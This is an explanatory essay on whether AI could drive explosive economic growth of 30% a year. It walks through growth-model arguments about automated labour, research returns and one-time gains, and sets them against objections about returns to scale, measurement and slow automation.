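# Is explosive economic growth from AI a robust prediction? The case from growth models and the slow-deployment objections

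## What does the prediction of explosive growth claim?

Explosive growth means the world economy growing by 30% a year or more, compared with about 3% today. Some economists and AI researchers expect this once artificial intelligence can do the work that people now do. Tom Davidson set out the case at length in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021), a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu reviewed the arguments on both sides in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (2023), a report for the research group Epoch AI. Both reports found the scenario plausible but not certain. Critics reply that automation and adoption would take too many decades for growth to come near that rate.

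### Output and doubling times

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the value of all the final goods and services a country produces in a year, and gross world product (GWP) is the total for the whole world. "Final" means that a loaf of bread counts but the flour in it doesn't, so nothing is counted twice. Real growth is growth after removing the effect of price rises. If bakers sell the same number of loaves at 5% higher prices, real GDP doesn't change. Davidson reports that real GDP per person in the richest and most technologically advanced countries has grown by about 2% a year since 1900. GWP grows a little faster because population rises and poorer countries catch up.

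Growth compounds, so small differences in the growth rate become large differences in output over time. At an annual growth rate g, output doubles in ln 2 / ln(1 + g) years.

| Growth per year | Output doubles in | Output after 10 years | Output after 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 23 years | 1.3 times | 2 times |
| 10% | 7 years | 2.6 times | 11 times |
| 15% | 5 years | 4 times | 33 times |
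| 30% | 2.6 years | 14 times | about 700 times |

The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to Explosive Growth* points out that even developing countries that are catching up rapidly have never grown at the rate in the last row.

### How fast counts as explosive

Erdil and Besiroglu call growth explosive when real gross world product in some year exceeds 130% of its highest value in any earlier year. They compare with the previous peak so that recoveries from a collapse don't count. An economy that lost half its output in a disaster and regained it a year later would grow by 100% in the recovery year but only return to its earlier level.

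The figure of 130% means a rise of 30%, but it is easy to misread. The economist Bryan Caplan bet the AI researcher Matthew Barnett that growth would not reach this threshold by 2043. When he announced the bet in Bet On It's *Explosive Growth Bet*, Caplan asked how GWP could "more than double in a year", which is over three times the growth that the terms require.

Forecasting tournaments and bets often use 15% growth as the threshold. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the XPT, a tournament on catastrophic risks, for subject experts and "superforecasters", people with a strong record on shorter-run questions. Hadshar, in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, gives the growth question as whether world GDP will ever exceed 115% of its previous peak. The *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), between a group that includes the philosopher William MacAskill and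 a group that includes the economist Benjamin Moll, applies the 15% threshold to real GDP per person in the United States, by the end of 2033. The fast-growth side put up $60,000 against $240,000, which implies a probability of 20%. A threshold for one country is much easier to reach than the same threshold for the world. The United States produces roughly a quarter of world output, so a year of 15% growth there and 3% everywhere else would raise world GDP by only about 6%.

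In public debate, "double-digit growth" means growth of 10% or more a year, and the phrase covers very different forecasts. OODA Loop's *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* lists Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, at 10–15% a year; the essayist Leopold Aschenbrenner at 30% or more; and the Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas, who advises people to plan for economic doublings in the 2030s. Growth of 12% would count as double-digit but fall short of the higher forecasts. Growth at the lower end of this range has precedents in single countries. Erdil and Besiroglu note that China sustained growth of around 10% a year while it caught up with richer economies, and occasionally reached about 15%. The world economy as a whole has never grown at close to 30% a year.

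### A conditional claim and a dated one

Two questions run together in most arguments about explosive growth, and Understanding AI's *The case for—and against—rapid AI-driven growth* separates them: how fast would the economy grow given human-level AI, and how likely is such AI in the next few decades? An answer to the former is a conditional claim: if AI can do nearly all work, growth explodes. The dated claim is that growth will explode by some particular year, and it needs both answers. Roughly,

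P(explosive growth by year T) ≈ P(AI can do nearly all work by T) × P(explosive growth by T, given such AI).

The condition is demanding. Software that matches an office worker at a screen does not meet it, because much of the economy is physical work. Understanding AI gives the examples of fixing a leaking toilet and looking after toddlers. Cost also matters, because an AI system that does a nurse's job for ten times a nurse's pay would not replace many nurses. Erdil and Besiroglu therefore have in mind AI that does the work for roughly what it costs to keep a person alive.

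Even careful writers blur the prediction of explosive growth by a certain date with the prediction of explosive growth if automation is nearly complete. In their introduction, Erdil and Besiroglu put the odds of widespread automation "and subsequent explosive growth" by 2100 at about even. In their discussion, they give the same odds only on condition of near-complete automation. Their arguments support this conditional claim, and they say that they do not argue for the unconditional one.

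A person can accept the conditional claim and still reject a near date. Erdil told Understanding AI that he expected AI able to automate all remote jobs to be about 40 years away. According to a summary by Markus' Academy, a Princeton webinar series, the economists Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti find that AI may bring explosive growth, but with a delay of 75 years, because a few tasks that improve slowly hold back everything that depends on them. They dispute how soon explosive growth would arrive but accept the mechanism behind it.

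Others find rapid progress in AI more plausible than the growth that is supposed to follow. Caplan conceded that he would probably lose an earlier bet with Barnett about AI, but he still expected permits, politics and scarce resources to keep GWP growth below 30%. Benjamin Jones, an economist at Northwestern University who reviewed Davidson's report, found the 30% figure implausible, but said that if robots had human-level minds and bodies, they could bring "really rapid growth", though less than 30%.

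The XPT forecasters answered the two questions separately in a survey after the tournament. The median superforecaster gave a 13% chance of AI that could cheaply and fully substitute for human labour (or transform the economy as deeply) by 2070, and a 3.8% chance of a year of growth above 15% by then. The ratio suggests they thought such AI would lead to growth above 15% by 2070 in less than a third of cases. The experts' figures were 25% and 16%, which suggests nearly two thirds. These ratios are rough, because dividing one group median by another need not give the median forecaster's ratio, and because the superforecasters inconsistently gave 15% growth a lower chance by 2100 than by 2070. Still, the two groups seem to have disagreed at least as much about AI's effect on growth as about when it would arrive.

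### The vocabulary of growth models

Arguments for the conditional claim come from growth models, which describe how an economy combines inputs into output and how the inputs themselves change.

An accumulable input is one whose stock people can increase by investing output. A bakery can invest its profits in more ovens, but it can't produce more bakers that way, because people take some twenty years to grow up. AI that did a baker's work would make labour accumulable in much the same way as ovens, and most of the models' explosive results start from that change.

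Total factor productivity (TFP) is output per unit of labour and capital combined, and economists use it to measure technology. If two bakeries have the same staff and ovens, but one bakes 10% more bread because it has a better method, its TFP is 10% higher.

The elasticity of substitution, written σ, measures how easily one input or task can replace another. It is the percentage by which the ratio of two inputs changes when their relative price changes by 1%. Shops that install self-checkout machines when cashiers' wages go up are substituting capital for labour. When σ is below 1, neither input can easily replace the other, so adding more of one alone soon stops helping. Many papers instead use ρ = (σ − 1)/σ, which is negative exactly when σ is below 1 (a σ of 0.5 gives a ρ of −1). A low σ produces weak links, which are tasks that stay slow or costly and so limit total output. For example,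 the clinical trial is the weak link in developing a new drug if it still takes six years when software can write the application in an hour.

A level effect is a one-time rise in output, as when a railway makes a country 5% richer and then adds nothing more. A growth effect is a lasting rise in the rate at which output grows, as when growth goes from 2% to 3% a year for good. A level effect can be enough for explosive growth, because the definition requires only one year of growth above the threshold. Suppose automation multiplied output by ten and growth then went back to normal. Spread evenly over eight years, that gain would mean growth of 33% a year, but over fifty years it would mean under 5% a year, which is too slow to count as explosive. The eventual gain is the same in both cases, so objections about slow automation and slow deployment can count strongly against explosive growth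 even if AI will make the world far richer.

### What "robust" could mean

Erdil and Besiroglu describe the prediction as robust across types of model. They find explosive growth in models where research drives technology and in models where technology is fixed, with either increasing or constant returns to scale, and with delays in investment. The result is therefore unlikely to be an artifact of one equation.

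They acknowledge that some models give explosive growth under almost any realistic values, while others do so only under some of them. In a model where growth comes purely from adding digital workers, they get explosive growth if matching a human brain takes 10¹⁵ computer operations a second. At 10¹⁶, which is still within the range of published estimates, explosive growth looks unlikely at the hardware prices of the time.

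In the most demanding sense, a prediction is robust only if it holds despite the factors that all the models leave out. Regulators, an unforeseen shortage or the habits of firms may prevent explosive growth even if every model's mathematics is sound. Agreement among models is weak evidence of this kind of robustness, because models that share a simplification will all be wrong if it fails. In Asterisk's *The Great Inflection?*, a debate about explosive growth, Besiroglu's opponent warned that the further a model is applied from the setting it was built to explain, the less one can trust its simplifications to be harmless.

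Erdil and Besiroglu seem to agree, judging by their probabilities. In almost every model they review, explosive growth is a serious prospect once AI can replace labour, yet they put the chance at about even. They clearly give the models a lot of weight, since they call any probability under 20% unreasonably low if AI can do most or all tasks. They say they are cautious because there are many objections and because the prediction requires using the models outside the conditions in which anyone has tested them. A reader who takes away only that the prediction is robust across models has misread the paper.

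### Inside and outside views

An inside view is a forecast built from a model of how the particular case works. An outside view starts from how often, or how fast, similar things have happened before. The reference class is the set of past cases the forecaster treats as similar. The terms come from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky.

Kahneman tells the story behind them in *Beware the ‘inside view’*. In the 1970s he led a team writing a school curriculum on judgment and decision making for the Israeli Ministry of Education. After about a year, he asked each member to write down how long a finished draft would take. Their answers ranged from one and a half to two and a half years. He then asked Seymour Fox, the team's curriculum expert, about other teams that had reached the same stage. Fox said that about 40% of them had never finished, and that all the finished ones he could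 recall had taken seven to ten years. He also ranked Kahneman's team slightly below average. Fox had known all this but hadn't connected it to his own estimate, which was as optimistic as everyone else's. The book took eight more years, and the ministry never used it.

In *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts*, Kahneman and Lovallo (1993) concluded that people anchor on plans and scenarios and neglect the statistics of the past when they treat their problem as unique. Kahneman called the accuracy of Fox's forecast a fluke and did not claim that one anecdote proved the general lesson. He said that an outside view gives a roughly correct estimate if the reference class is properly chosen.

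The main difficulty in taking an outside view of explosive growth is finding a reference class. Fox could remember several teams much like his own, but nobody has seen an economy in which machines can do nearly all the work. Forecasters have to use other cases, and different choices lead to opposite conclusions. Electricity, cars and computers are one possible class, and none of them raised growth per person in the leading economies much above its usual 2%. In the Asterisk debate, Besiroglu used farming and the Industrial Revolution instead, and concluded that acceleration on this scale is something of a historical norm.

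### Would GDP register it?

The definition relies on official statistics, so the economy might change radically while measured growth stayed modest. Erdil and Besiroglu take this objection seriously and list ways the statistics could miss growth. Statistical agencies are slow to include new kinds of product (electric cars took years to show up properly in GDP). They may sample too rarely to catch a short burst of growth, and they adjust imperfectly for quality. GDP also mostly leaves out the benefits of free services such as online search.

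They nevertheless think mismeasurement is unlikely to hide explosive growth. Studies of the large rich economies find that early GDP estimates do not differ systematically from the later, fuller ones. They cite an estimate that counting free online content would have added 0.03 percentage points a year to US growth between 1995 and 2014, when growth averaged 2.5%. Other estimates are a few tenths of a point, still small next to the 27-point gap between 3% and 30% growth. They also expect statistical agencies in a booming economy to have bigger budgets, better tools and strong pressure to keep up.

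The evidence on revisions is weaker than it looks, because it compares an agency's early figures with its own later ones and so would miss any flaw in the method that both share. The errors of the past two decades may also be a poor guide to explosive growth. The economist Anton Korinek told Understanding AI that much of this growth would come as better quality and new goods rather than larger quantities. Agencies measure quality and new goods worst. Erdil and Besiroglu also settle part of the question by definition, since they count only figures from agencies that work at least as well as today's best and that include new products.

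Errors can also run the other way. The IMF's *AI Can Lift Global Growth* (2026) argues that GDP may overstate AI's immediate contribution, by counting huge capital outlays, while understating its wider benefits. For example, firms often book the cost of training a large model as a running expense, so national accounts do not treat it as an investment. If nobody can tell in advance whether GDP will overstate or understate growth, it is sensible to follow Erdil and Besiroglu's suggestion that people who are confident either way about explosive growth appearing in the statistics should become somewhat less confident.

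People who bet on the question have had to address such worries in their terms. The bet between MacAskill's and Moll's groups counts only human beings in the population, even if official statistics some day include AI systems, and goes to an arbiter if the US government abandons the data series. Barnett made another bet with Ted Sanders, with the same 2043 deadline, which he can also win if world energy consumption in any year exceeds 130% of its previous peak. Energy use does not depend on how statisticians value new products, but it would miss growth that came mainly from making better things with the same amount of energy.

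## Why do growth models predict explosive growth once AI replaces labour?

Growth models predict explosive growth because AI would turn labour into an input that investment can increase. In the Hear This Idea podcast interview *Tamay Besiroglu on Explosive Growth from AI*, Besiroglu said that labour, the one major input that investment can't yet increase, is also the largest, receiving 65–70% of world output. If AI could do the work, an economy could spend its output on more AI workers, which would then produce more output.

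Erdil and Besiroglu develop this idea by arguing that a larger automated economy would do more research and so grow ever faster, that cheap AI workers could bring explosive growth even if technology stood still, and that automating most tasks would raise output enormously even if people had to keep doing the rest. These arguments rely on different assumptions, so an objection that defeats one may not apply to another.

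### Increasing returns from research

For an economy in which AI can do all the work, Erdil and Besiroglu write output as

Y = A K^β

where Y is output, A is technology (total factor productivity) and K is the stock of everything the economy can accumulate, which now includes AI workers as well as machines and buildings. The exponent β gives the returns to scale. Doubling K multiplies output by 2^β if technology stays the same.

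Economists usually expect β to be close to 1 because of the replication argument. If a factory and its AI staff make a thousand cars a week, a second identical factory should make another thousand. Research then raises output further, because any number of people can use the same idea at once. A better baking method, for example, works in every bakery.

Technology improves according to

growth rate of A ∝ A^(−φ) × I^λ

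where I is investment in research. A larger φ means that ideas get harder to find more quickly as technology advances. A larger λ means that extra research effort speeds progress more. For technology to keep growing at a constant rate, I^λ has to grow as fast as A^φ. Each 1% of growth in research effort therefore supports λ/φ per cent of growth in technology. Nicholas Bloom and three co-authors, in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), estimated this ratio at about 0.32 for the United States.

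Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, a survey that they revised in 2025 and published in the *Annual Review of Economics* in 2026, show in a few steps when growth accelerates:

1. Suppose capital keeps pace with output, so that K is proportional to Y. Then Y ∝ A × Y^β, which rearranges to Y ∝ A^(1/(1−β)) when β is below 1.
2. Suppose research receives a fixed share of output, so that I is also proportional to Y. The growth rate of technology is then proportional to A^(λ/(1−β) − φ).
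3. If that exponent is positive, each advance in technology makes the next one come faster. It is positive when λ/(1−β) > φ, or equivalently when λ/φ + β > 1.

Erdil and Besiroglu derive the same condition in a longer proof that does not assume capital keeps pace with output. If λ/φ is 0.32, growth accelerates for any β above 0.68.

At this threshold, doubling all inputs exactly doubles output. In the long run, doubling research effort multiplies technology by 2^0.32, an increase of about 25%. If β is 0.68, doubling K raises output only 1.6 times, and better technology brings it to twice the original. If β is 1, doubling K doubles output, and better technology brings it to 2.5 times the original. Above the threshold, doubling the inputs more than doubles output, so the next doubling comes sooner. Economists call this hyperbolic growth, and in the equations output becomes infinite at a finite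 date. No real economy could do that, so the equations must fail before then.

Today K does not include labour. Capital receives about a third of income, which suggests a β of about 0.33. Adding the λ/φ of 0.32 gives 0.65, well below the 1 needed for growth to accelerate. Automation makes labour part of K, which adds labour's share of income to β. Trammell and Korinek put the share of land and other natural resources at under 5%, which would leave a β of about 0.95 after full automation. Growth would then accelerate unless λ/φ fell from 0.32 to below 0.05.

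That wide margin supports only the prediction that growth will accelerate, and the acceleration can be very slow. In Erdil and Besiroglu's proof, the growth rate rises at least in proportion to output raised to the power (λ/φ + β − 1)/(1/φ + β). If β and λ are both 1 and λ/φ is 0.32, the power is about 0.24. On the slowest path this allows, growth that began at 3% a year would reach 30% only after output had risen more than 10,000-fold. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that, with no gains in efficiency, the Earth has room for roughly a thousandfold rise in energy use and a hundredfold rise in built-up land. The economy could therefore run short of resources before growth reaches 30%, even if growth accelerates as the theory predicts. They concede that the acceleration might stop before that point.

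In *Explosive Growth from AI*, Epoch AI's summary of their paper, Erdil and Besiroglu call this feedback between output and research the strongest argument for explosive growth. It is a strong argument that growth would speed up, but to reach 30% growth within a few decades, the economy would also need a fast start, which depends on how cheaply it could add AI workers.

### AI workers without new technology

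Erdil and Besiroglu next assume that technology does not improve at all:

Y = A L^0.7 K^0.3

Here L counts human and AI workers together, K is other capital, and A is fixed. The economy invests a share s of its output, partly in AI workers at a cost of c dollars each and partly in other capital. Long-run growth is fastest when 70% of investment goes to AI workers and 30% to everything else. To find A, they use figures for the United States in 2019: output of $20 trillion, 180 million workers and $70 trillion of capital. The long-run growth rate is then about

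1262 × s × c^(−0.7)

For growth of 30% or more, c must be no higher than s^(10/7) × $150,000.

Erdil and Besiroglu estimate c, the cost of an AI worker, from the price of computation. In a 2020 report for Open Philanthropy, Joseph Carlsmith's best guess for the human brain was 10¹⁵ operations a second, or about 3 × 10²² a year. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that machine-learning hardware in 2023 could perform about 2 × 10¹⁸ operations a year for each dollar spent. If AI software were as efficient as the brain, an AI worker would therefore cost about $15,000. At that cost, the growth rate is 1.5 times the saving rate, so the economy would grow 30% a year if it invested 20% of its output. Western countries have often saved that much, and several East Asian countries have saved considerably more.

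At Carlsmith's higher estimate of 10¹⁶ operations a second, an AI worker would cost $150,000. The economy would then grow at 6% with a 20% saving rate, and would have to invest practically all its output to grow at 30%.

Even in the favourable case, growth only just reaches 30%, so a modest setback brings it below that rate. The rates in the table come from the same equations, with one assumption changed at a time.

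| Assumption | Long-run growth at a 20% saving rate |
|---|---|
| AI worker costs $15,000 | 30% |
| Brain performs 10¹⁶ operations a second | 6% |
| Every AI worker also needs a $100,000 robot | 7% |
| Investment takes effect after an average of three years or so | 19% |
| AI workers and other capital lose 30% of their value each year | about 0% |
| Hardware becomes ten times cheaper | 150% |

Erdil and Besiroglu treat depreciation as negligible next to growth of 30%, but it deserves more attention. They assume that a chip lasts three years, so the economy would have to replace about a third of its AI workers every year. In a footnote they say that depreciation of around 30% would double the required saving rate to 40%. East Asian countries have reached that rate, but it is much harder to call normal than 20%. Erdil and Besiroglu also describe their result as robust to delays in investment,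 because a delay of a few years lowers growth only to about 60% of its former rate, or 19%. That would still be extraordinary, but it would not meet their own definition of explosive growth.

Other factors favour the argument. When the paper was written, the price of a given amount of computation was halving about every 2.5 years. Hardware would then become ten times cheaper in a little over eight years, which would cancel out the higher estimate for the brain. Developers can also copy their best system freely and spread the cost of training over every copy, and AI software may eventually use computation more efficiently than the brain does. Erdil and Besiroglu leave out the cost of the robots that physical work would require. They put industrial systems for jobs such as spot welding at around $100,000 each but expect prices to fall as production grows.

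Growth could be faster at first than in the long run, because the first AI workers would have plenty of existing machinery to work with. A fifth of US output in 2019 was about $4 trillion, enough to buy some 270 million AI workers at $15,000 each, which is more than the American workforce. One year of such spending would bring explosive growth to the United States if enough chips were available. Trammell and Korinek report an estimate that all the Nvidia AI chips in existence in early 2026 could run only about 10 million brain-equivalents. That stock had been doubling every ten months for six years, and at the same pace it would take about four more years before it could run 270 million. Erdil and Besiroglu also acknowledge that they hold prices fixed, although a sudden rush to buy would push them up.

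The calculation also uses US figures, although explosive growth is a claim about the world economy. In countries where workers produce less, an AI worker of the same quality adds less output for its price, so the formula gives slower growth.

A further doubt concerns what so many workers would produce. A country with twice as many people usually has about twice the output but no more output per person. In an automated economy, the number of workers would multiply while the human population stayed roughly the same, so the extra output would have to raise living standards. Making each person ten times richer may be harder than supplying ten times as many people with the same goods. Erdil and Besiroglu accept that this would make explosive growth significantly more difficult if AI did little to speed up research. But they reply that most countries could increase their output by orders of magnitude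 by bringing everyone up to the living standard of their richest residents, which requires no new technology.

### A large one-time gain

The third argument allows people to keep some tasks permanently. Erdil and Besiroglu suppose that output combines many tasks of equal importance, that tasks need each other (so ρ is negative), and that AI supplies practically unlimited work on all but a fraction f of them. Output then rises by a factor of

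f^((1−ρ)/ρ)

If people keep a tenth of the tasks and ρ is −1 (a σ of 0.5), the exponent is −2, so output rises by a factor of 0.1^(−2), or 100. This case works like a production line on which every product passes through each task in turn. If AI makes nine tenths of the tasks instantaneous, each product takes a tenth of the time, so output rises tenfold. The workers who used to do those tasks can then move to the remaining ones, and with ten times as many people on each, output rises tenfold again.

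In the pessimistic case, people keep a quarter of the tasks and the elasticity of substitution between tasks, σ, is 1/3, so ρ is −2. The exponent is then −1.5, so output rises eightfold. Most of that gain depends on displaced workers changing jobs. If they left the workforce instead, output would only double.

The last column below gives the longest period over which the economy could spread such a gain evenly and still grow at 30% a year.

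| Tasks left to people | σ | Rise in output | Longest period at 30% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.5 | 100 times | 18 years |
| 10% | 1/3 | 32 times | 13 years |
| 25% | 0.5 | 16 times | 11 years |
| 25% | 1/3 | 8 times | 8 years |
| 50% | 0.5 | 4 times | 5 years |

Automating the last few tasks may add far more to output than automating the early ones, so a slower transition could still include a year of explosive growth.

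The assumption of unlimited AI labour also inflates the larger figures. Suppose people keep a tenth of the tasks and σ is 0.5, but AI increases the work done on the automated tasks only tenfold. Output then rises 10-fold, rather than the 100-fold it would with unlimited AI labour. Even a hundredfold increase in that work would raise output only about 53-fold. An economy would need an enormous number of AI workers to come close to the full gain, so the questions about the cost of chips apply here too.

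No one has a good measurement of σ for tasks either. Erdil and Besiroglu rely on estimates of how easily capital replaces labour in the United States, which range from 0.45 to 0.87. Tasks may depend on each other more strongly than these estimates imply, and economists who calibrate weak-link models to past growth find much smaller gains. Erdil and Besiroglu also see no clear reason why f should be below 25%, and they advise caution about relying on this argument if the other two fail.

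### What other models add

Erdil and Besiroglu mostly consider AI that fully replaces workers. Trammell and Korinek show that a weaker condition is enough. Capital only has to become a close enough substitute for labour that the elasticity of substitution between them, σ, rises above 1. People could remain better than machines at some things, and growth would still take off because output would no longer depend on the number of people. Most studies put σ at or below 1 today, so AI would have to change how the economy works, not just improve existing machines.

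They also add land and other natural resources in fixed supply. If technology improves at a steady rate and automated labour and capital can partly make up for scarce land, then

long-run growth = growth of technology ÷ land's share of income

With a land share of 5% and technology improving by 1% a year, the economy grows at 20% a year. The same formula gives 1.5% when labour is also fixed and capital receives only a third of income. The 20% rate still falls short of 30%, and doubling the land share to 10% would halve it. If machines couldn't substitute for land at all, growth would eventually depend on how fast people learned to use land more efficiently. Trammell and Korinek think such a hard limit is unlikely in the foreseeable future, because the resource share is small and not noticeably rising.

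Automating research alone has a much less certain effect. Trammell and Korinek find that if λ/φ is one third and production still depends on people, automating research raises the long-run growth rate of technology from a third of the population growth rate to half of it. Population growth is low, so that isn't explosive. The case for an explosion led by AI research depends on higher returns in particular fields. For semiconductors, for example, λ/φ may be about 5 if the industry did not benefit from discoveries elsewhere.

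*Data-Driven Automation* (2026) weakens the requirement on σ. In its model, firms collect data as they produce and use it to automate more tasks. Even if capital and labour are complements at any given level of automation, automation spreads as data and capital build up, until capital does almost everything and output becomes infinite in finite time. This suggests that a σ below 1 today need not rule out explosive growth later, provided that automation keeps spreading to new tasks.

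All these models more or less take as given the arrival of capable AI or the rule by which automation spreads. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) is a simulation that is meant to derive these instead. In it, investment in chips and research increases the computation available to AI, which lets AI do a larger share of tasks and more of each one. This automation raises output, some of which pays for further investment. Users can make tasks depend more strongly on each other, make it more expensive to expand capital quickly, add a fixed resource such as land, or have displaced workers either move to other tasks or leave the workforce.

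This makes GATE useful for finding out which assumptions matter, but it is not an independent test of the prediction. In its standard form, an ideal planner who foresees the benefits of AI decides how much to invest. Real investors face uncertainty and don't capture all the benefits of research, so they would probably invest less. GATE includes optional settings for both problems. The GATE paper acknowledges that the model leaves out data shortages and the appearance of new tasks, either of which could slow automation. It also leaves out technical progress unrelated to AI, which would make growth faster.

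### Hammond's objections to the returns assumptions

Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation expects AI to speed up growth considerably, but not to sustain growth of 30% a year. He objects that explosive growth follows trivially from a "knife-edge" in the models. If the exponent on capital is exactly 1, growth can continue forever without new technology. If it is slightly lower, growth eventually fades, and if it is slightly higher, output goes to infinity.

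This objection is serious for forecasts about the distant future but matters less over a few decades. If the exponent is 0.95, technology stands still and growth starts at 30%, growth slows only to about 24% by the time capital has increased a hundredfold. With an exponent of 0.68, it slows to about 7%. The results about AI workers therefore still hold if returns diminish slightly, but not if they diminish strongly.

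Hammond also doubts that research can make up the difference, citing Bloom and co-authors' finding that US research productivity halves every 13 years. The ratio of 0.32 already includes that decline, so the finding is not a separate reason for doubt. His stronger objection is that the ratio itself may fall towards zero without a major technological breakthrough. The estimate comes from decades when the number of researchers grew by a few per cent a year, and AI could increase research effort much faster. If thousands of AI scientists had to wait for the same experiment, extra scientists would add little.

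A related objection is that increasing returns within each business need not produce increasing returns for the whole economy. Hammond writes that a pizzeria may become more efficient as it grows, but customers eventually tire of pizza and turn to hamburgers, where ideas about pizza are of limited use. Erdil and Besiroglu partly avoid this problem by using an estimate for the entire US economy. But Hammond is right that some newer growth theories have no such scale effect, because research effort spreads over more and more products.

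Trammell and Korinek find that even if research loses its returns and technology can improve only at a constant rate, automating production still makes growth accelerate, because each machine gets better at building other machines. The growth rate rises by the same percentage each year as technology, so if technology improves by 1% a year, growth would take about 110 years to rise from 10% to 30%. The starting growth rate therefore largely determines how soon growth becomes explosive.

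Hammond also suggests that technology improves by a constant amount each year, not a constant percentage. He cites the economist Thomas Philippon, who found that the size of US productivity gains clearly shifted only once in 130 years, around 1930, after electricity spread. If Philippon is right, AI might increase the yearly gain, but the percentage growth rate would still gradually fall afterwards. This would defeat the argument from research but not the arguments from AI workers or the one-time gain, since neither needs technology to improve once capable AI exists.

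Finally, Hammond argues that production needs buyers. A rich collector can own hundreds of cars but has only 24 hours a day to drive them. Human demand may well limit consumption in this way, but GDP also counts investment, so output could grow rapidly for some time while the economy built power stations, chip factories and robots. Hammond replies that investment without enough consumers ends in waste, like China's empty housing developments.

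### Using the models outside their data

Economists have fitted growth models to economies that grow at about 2% per person a year and in which people do most of the work. Hammond sees no good reason to expect returns to scale measured in these economies to hold in very different ones. He notes that even with plenty of data, economists still disagree about which model best explains why some countries are richer than others. Poor migrants to the United States immediately close 40% or more of the wage gap with Americans, which suggests to him that technology and institutions matter more than the inputs people can accumulate.

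Erdil and Besiroglu defend their research-based model by pointing out that it explains why growth accelerated in the past, when more food supported more people and more people had more ideas, and why the acceleration ended once population growth slowed. But they give some weight to theories in which institutions are more fundamental, and they accept that economies with many more workers might not grow as the model predicts.

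Erdil and Besiroglu's calculation for AI workers assumes that σ between labour and capital stays at 1 even as capital per worker falls about sixtyfold. In 2019 the United States had about $390,000 of capital for each worker. In the long run of the model, an economy with $15,000 AI workers has only about $6,400 of other capital for each one. Keeping σ at 1 means that a great many workers can largely make up for the lack of buildings and equipment. The estimates of σ they cite in discussing one-time gains are all below 1.

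With the same US figures, a saving rate of 20% and no depreciation, those estimates imply long-run growth of about 24% if σ is 0.87 and about 10% if it is 0.45. Both rates are several times higher than today's but below 30%. Cheaper chips could make up some of the loss, but with a low σ they would help less and less, because the economy would be short of buildings and equipment for its AI workers to use.

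## Could automation take so long that growth never explodes?

Even an enormous gain from automation will not make growth explosive if it arrives slowly enough. The slow-automation objection is that AI will become able to do different tasks at widely separated dates, perhaps because learning to fit a kitchen takes vastly more computation and data than learning to translate a letter. Erdil and Besiroglu find this more compelling than most objections to explosive growth, but think it is unlikely to be correct.

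### Why tasks could fall decades apart

This objection concerns what AI systems can do, not laws or the habits of firms. Developers improve AI largely by training it with more computation and more data, and both take time to accumulate. If the hardest tasks need many orders of magnitude (factors of ten) more of either than the easiest, AI will start to affect the economy long before it can run all of it. Offices might automate their paperwork in one decade, while building sites wait another five decades for a capable robot. The total gain could be as large as the models predict without growth being unusually fast in any single year.

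Machines' existing abilities vary this widely. In *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, Erdil (2025) estimates that computers are billions of times faster than people at arithmetic, a thousand times faster at translation, and less than ten times faster at jobs that require a series of decisions, such as researching a report online. He attributes the pattern to Moravec's paradox, the observation that skills people find effortless, such as picking up a cup, are often the hardest for machines. Evolution has refined those skills far more than it has refined arithmetic.

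In a March 2025 Epoch AI podcast, Erdil illustrated the point with chess. Computers needed about 100,000 times more effective computation to go from average club player to world champion. Human brains differ far less in size or energy use, which suggests evolution never adapted them to chess. By contrast, nearly everyone can assemble flat-pack furniture, so Erdil and Barnett expect that skill to be much harder to automate.

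Differences in data could spread the dates of automation further apart. Erdil told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that many human skills lack good training data. In *Data-Driven Automation*, firms learn to automate from the data they produce. The industries that automate first can pull further ahead because they produce more and so gain more data, little of which other industries can use. Automation spreads faster where tasks share underlying skills. Even so, people in the model keep doing a "fat tail" of tasks for a long time, because machines able to do them would need too much expensive computation.

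The table shows the average growth rate that a given total gain produces when it arrives evenly. The rates come from compound-growth arithmetic, not from any study, and exclude growth from other sources.

| Total gain from automation | Over 20 years | Over 40 years | Over 80 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100-fold | 26% a year | 12% a year | 6% a year |
| 10,000-fold | 58% a year | 26% a year | 12% a year |

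Erdil and Besiroglu themselves give the example of a 10,000-fold gain over 80 years. People would become vastly richer, but growth would stay well below 30% a year.

Growth might still explode after a slow transition, because labour could be accumulated once machines could do all the work. Slow automation would rule out explosive growth, rather than postpone it, only if something else ran short first. Land is a candidate, because a slow transition could use up the Earth's remaining room for building before automation was complete.

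### How large the gap in computation might be

Erdil and Besiroglu reply that detailed studies of AI progress do not support a delay of 80 years. They estimate that AI able to automate the whole economy could plausibly need up to around ten orders of magnitude more training computation than AI that noticeably affects the economy. They think developers would take at most 30 to 40 years to close that gap. They cite Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on "biological anchors" and a later study by Davidson that extends it.

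According to Epoch AI's guide to her report, Cotra treated computation as the main bottleneck to AI progress. She estimated the computation needed to train a transformative system, using comparisons such as the computing power of the human brain, and then projected when developers could afford it. This method gives a date for one threshold but doesn't measure how much harder some tasks are to automate than others.

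Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, estimated how much more "effective compute" developers would need to go from AI that can readily do 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, to AI that can do all of them. Effective compute is the amount of computation multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms, so halving the computation an algorithm needs counts the same as doubling the number of chips.

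Davidson's best guess was that the gap is four orders of magnitude, with anything from one to eight plausible. He admits the evidence is weak. OpenAI trained GPT-3 with about 300 times as much computation as GPT-2, and Davidson guessed that two more improvements of that size might be enough, or about five orders of magnitude. Extrapolating from the relationship between brain size and IQ suggested only about two orders of magnitude.

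The upper limit comes from a separate calculation. Davidson's median estimate was that human-level AI would need 10³⁶ operations with 2020 algorithms. He doubted that 10²⁷ operations, about 300 times the largest training run at the time, would be enough for even 20% of cognitive tasks. If both judgments are right, the gap between 20% of tasks and human-level AI is less than nine orders of magnitude, close to Erdil and Besiroglu's ten. The limit would be higher if human-level AI needs more than 10³⁶ operations.

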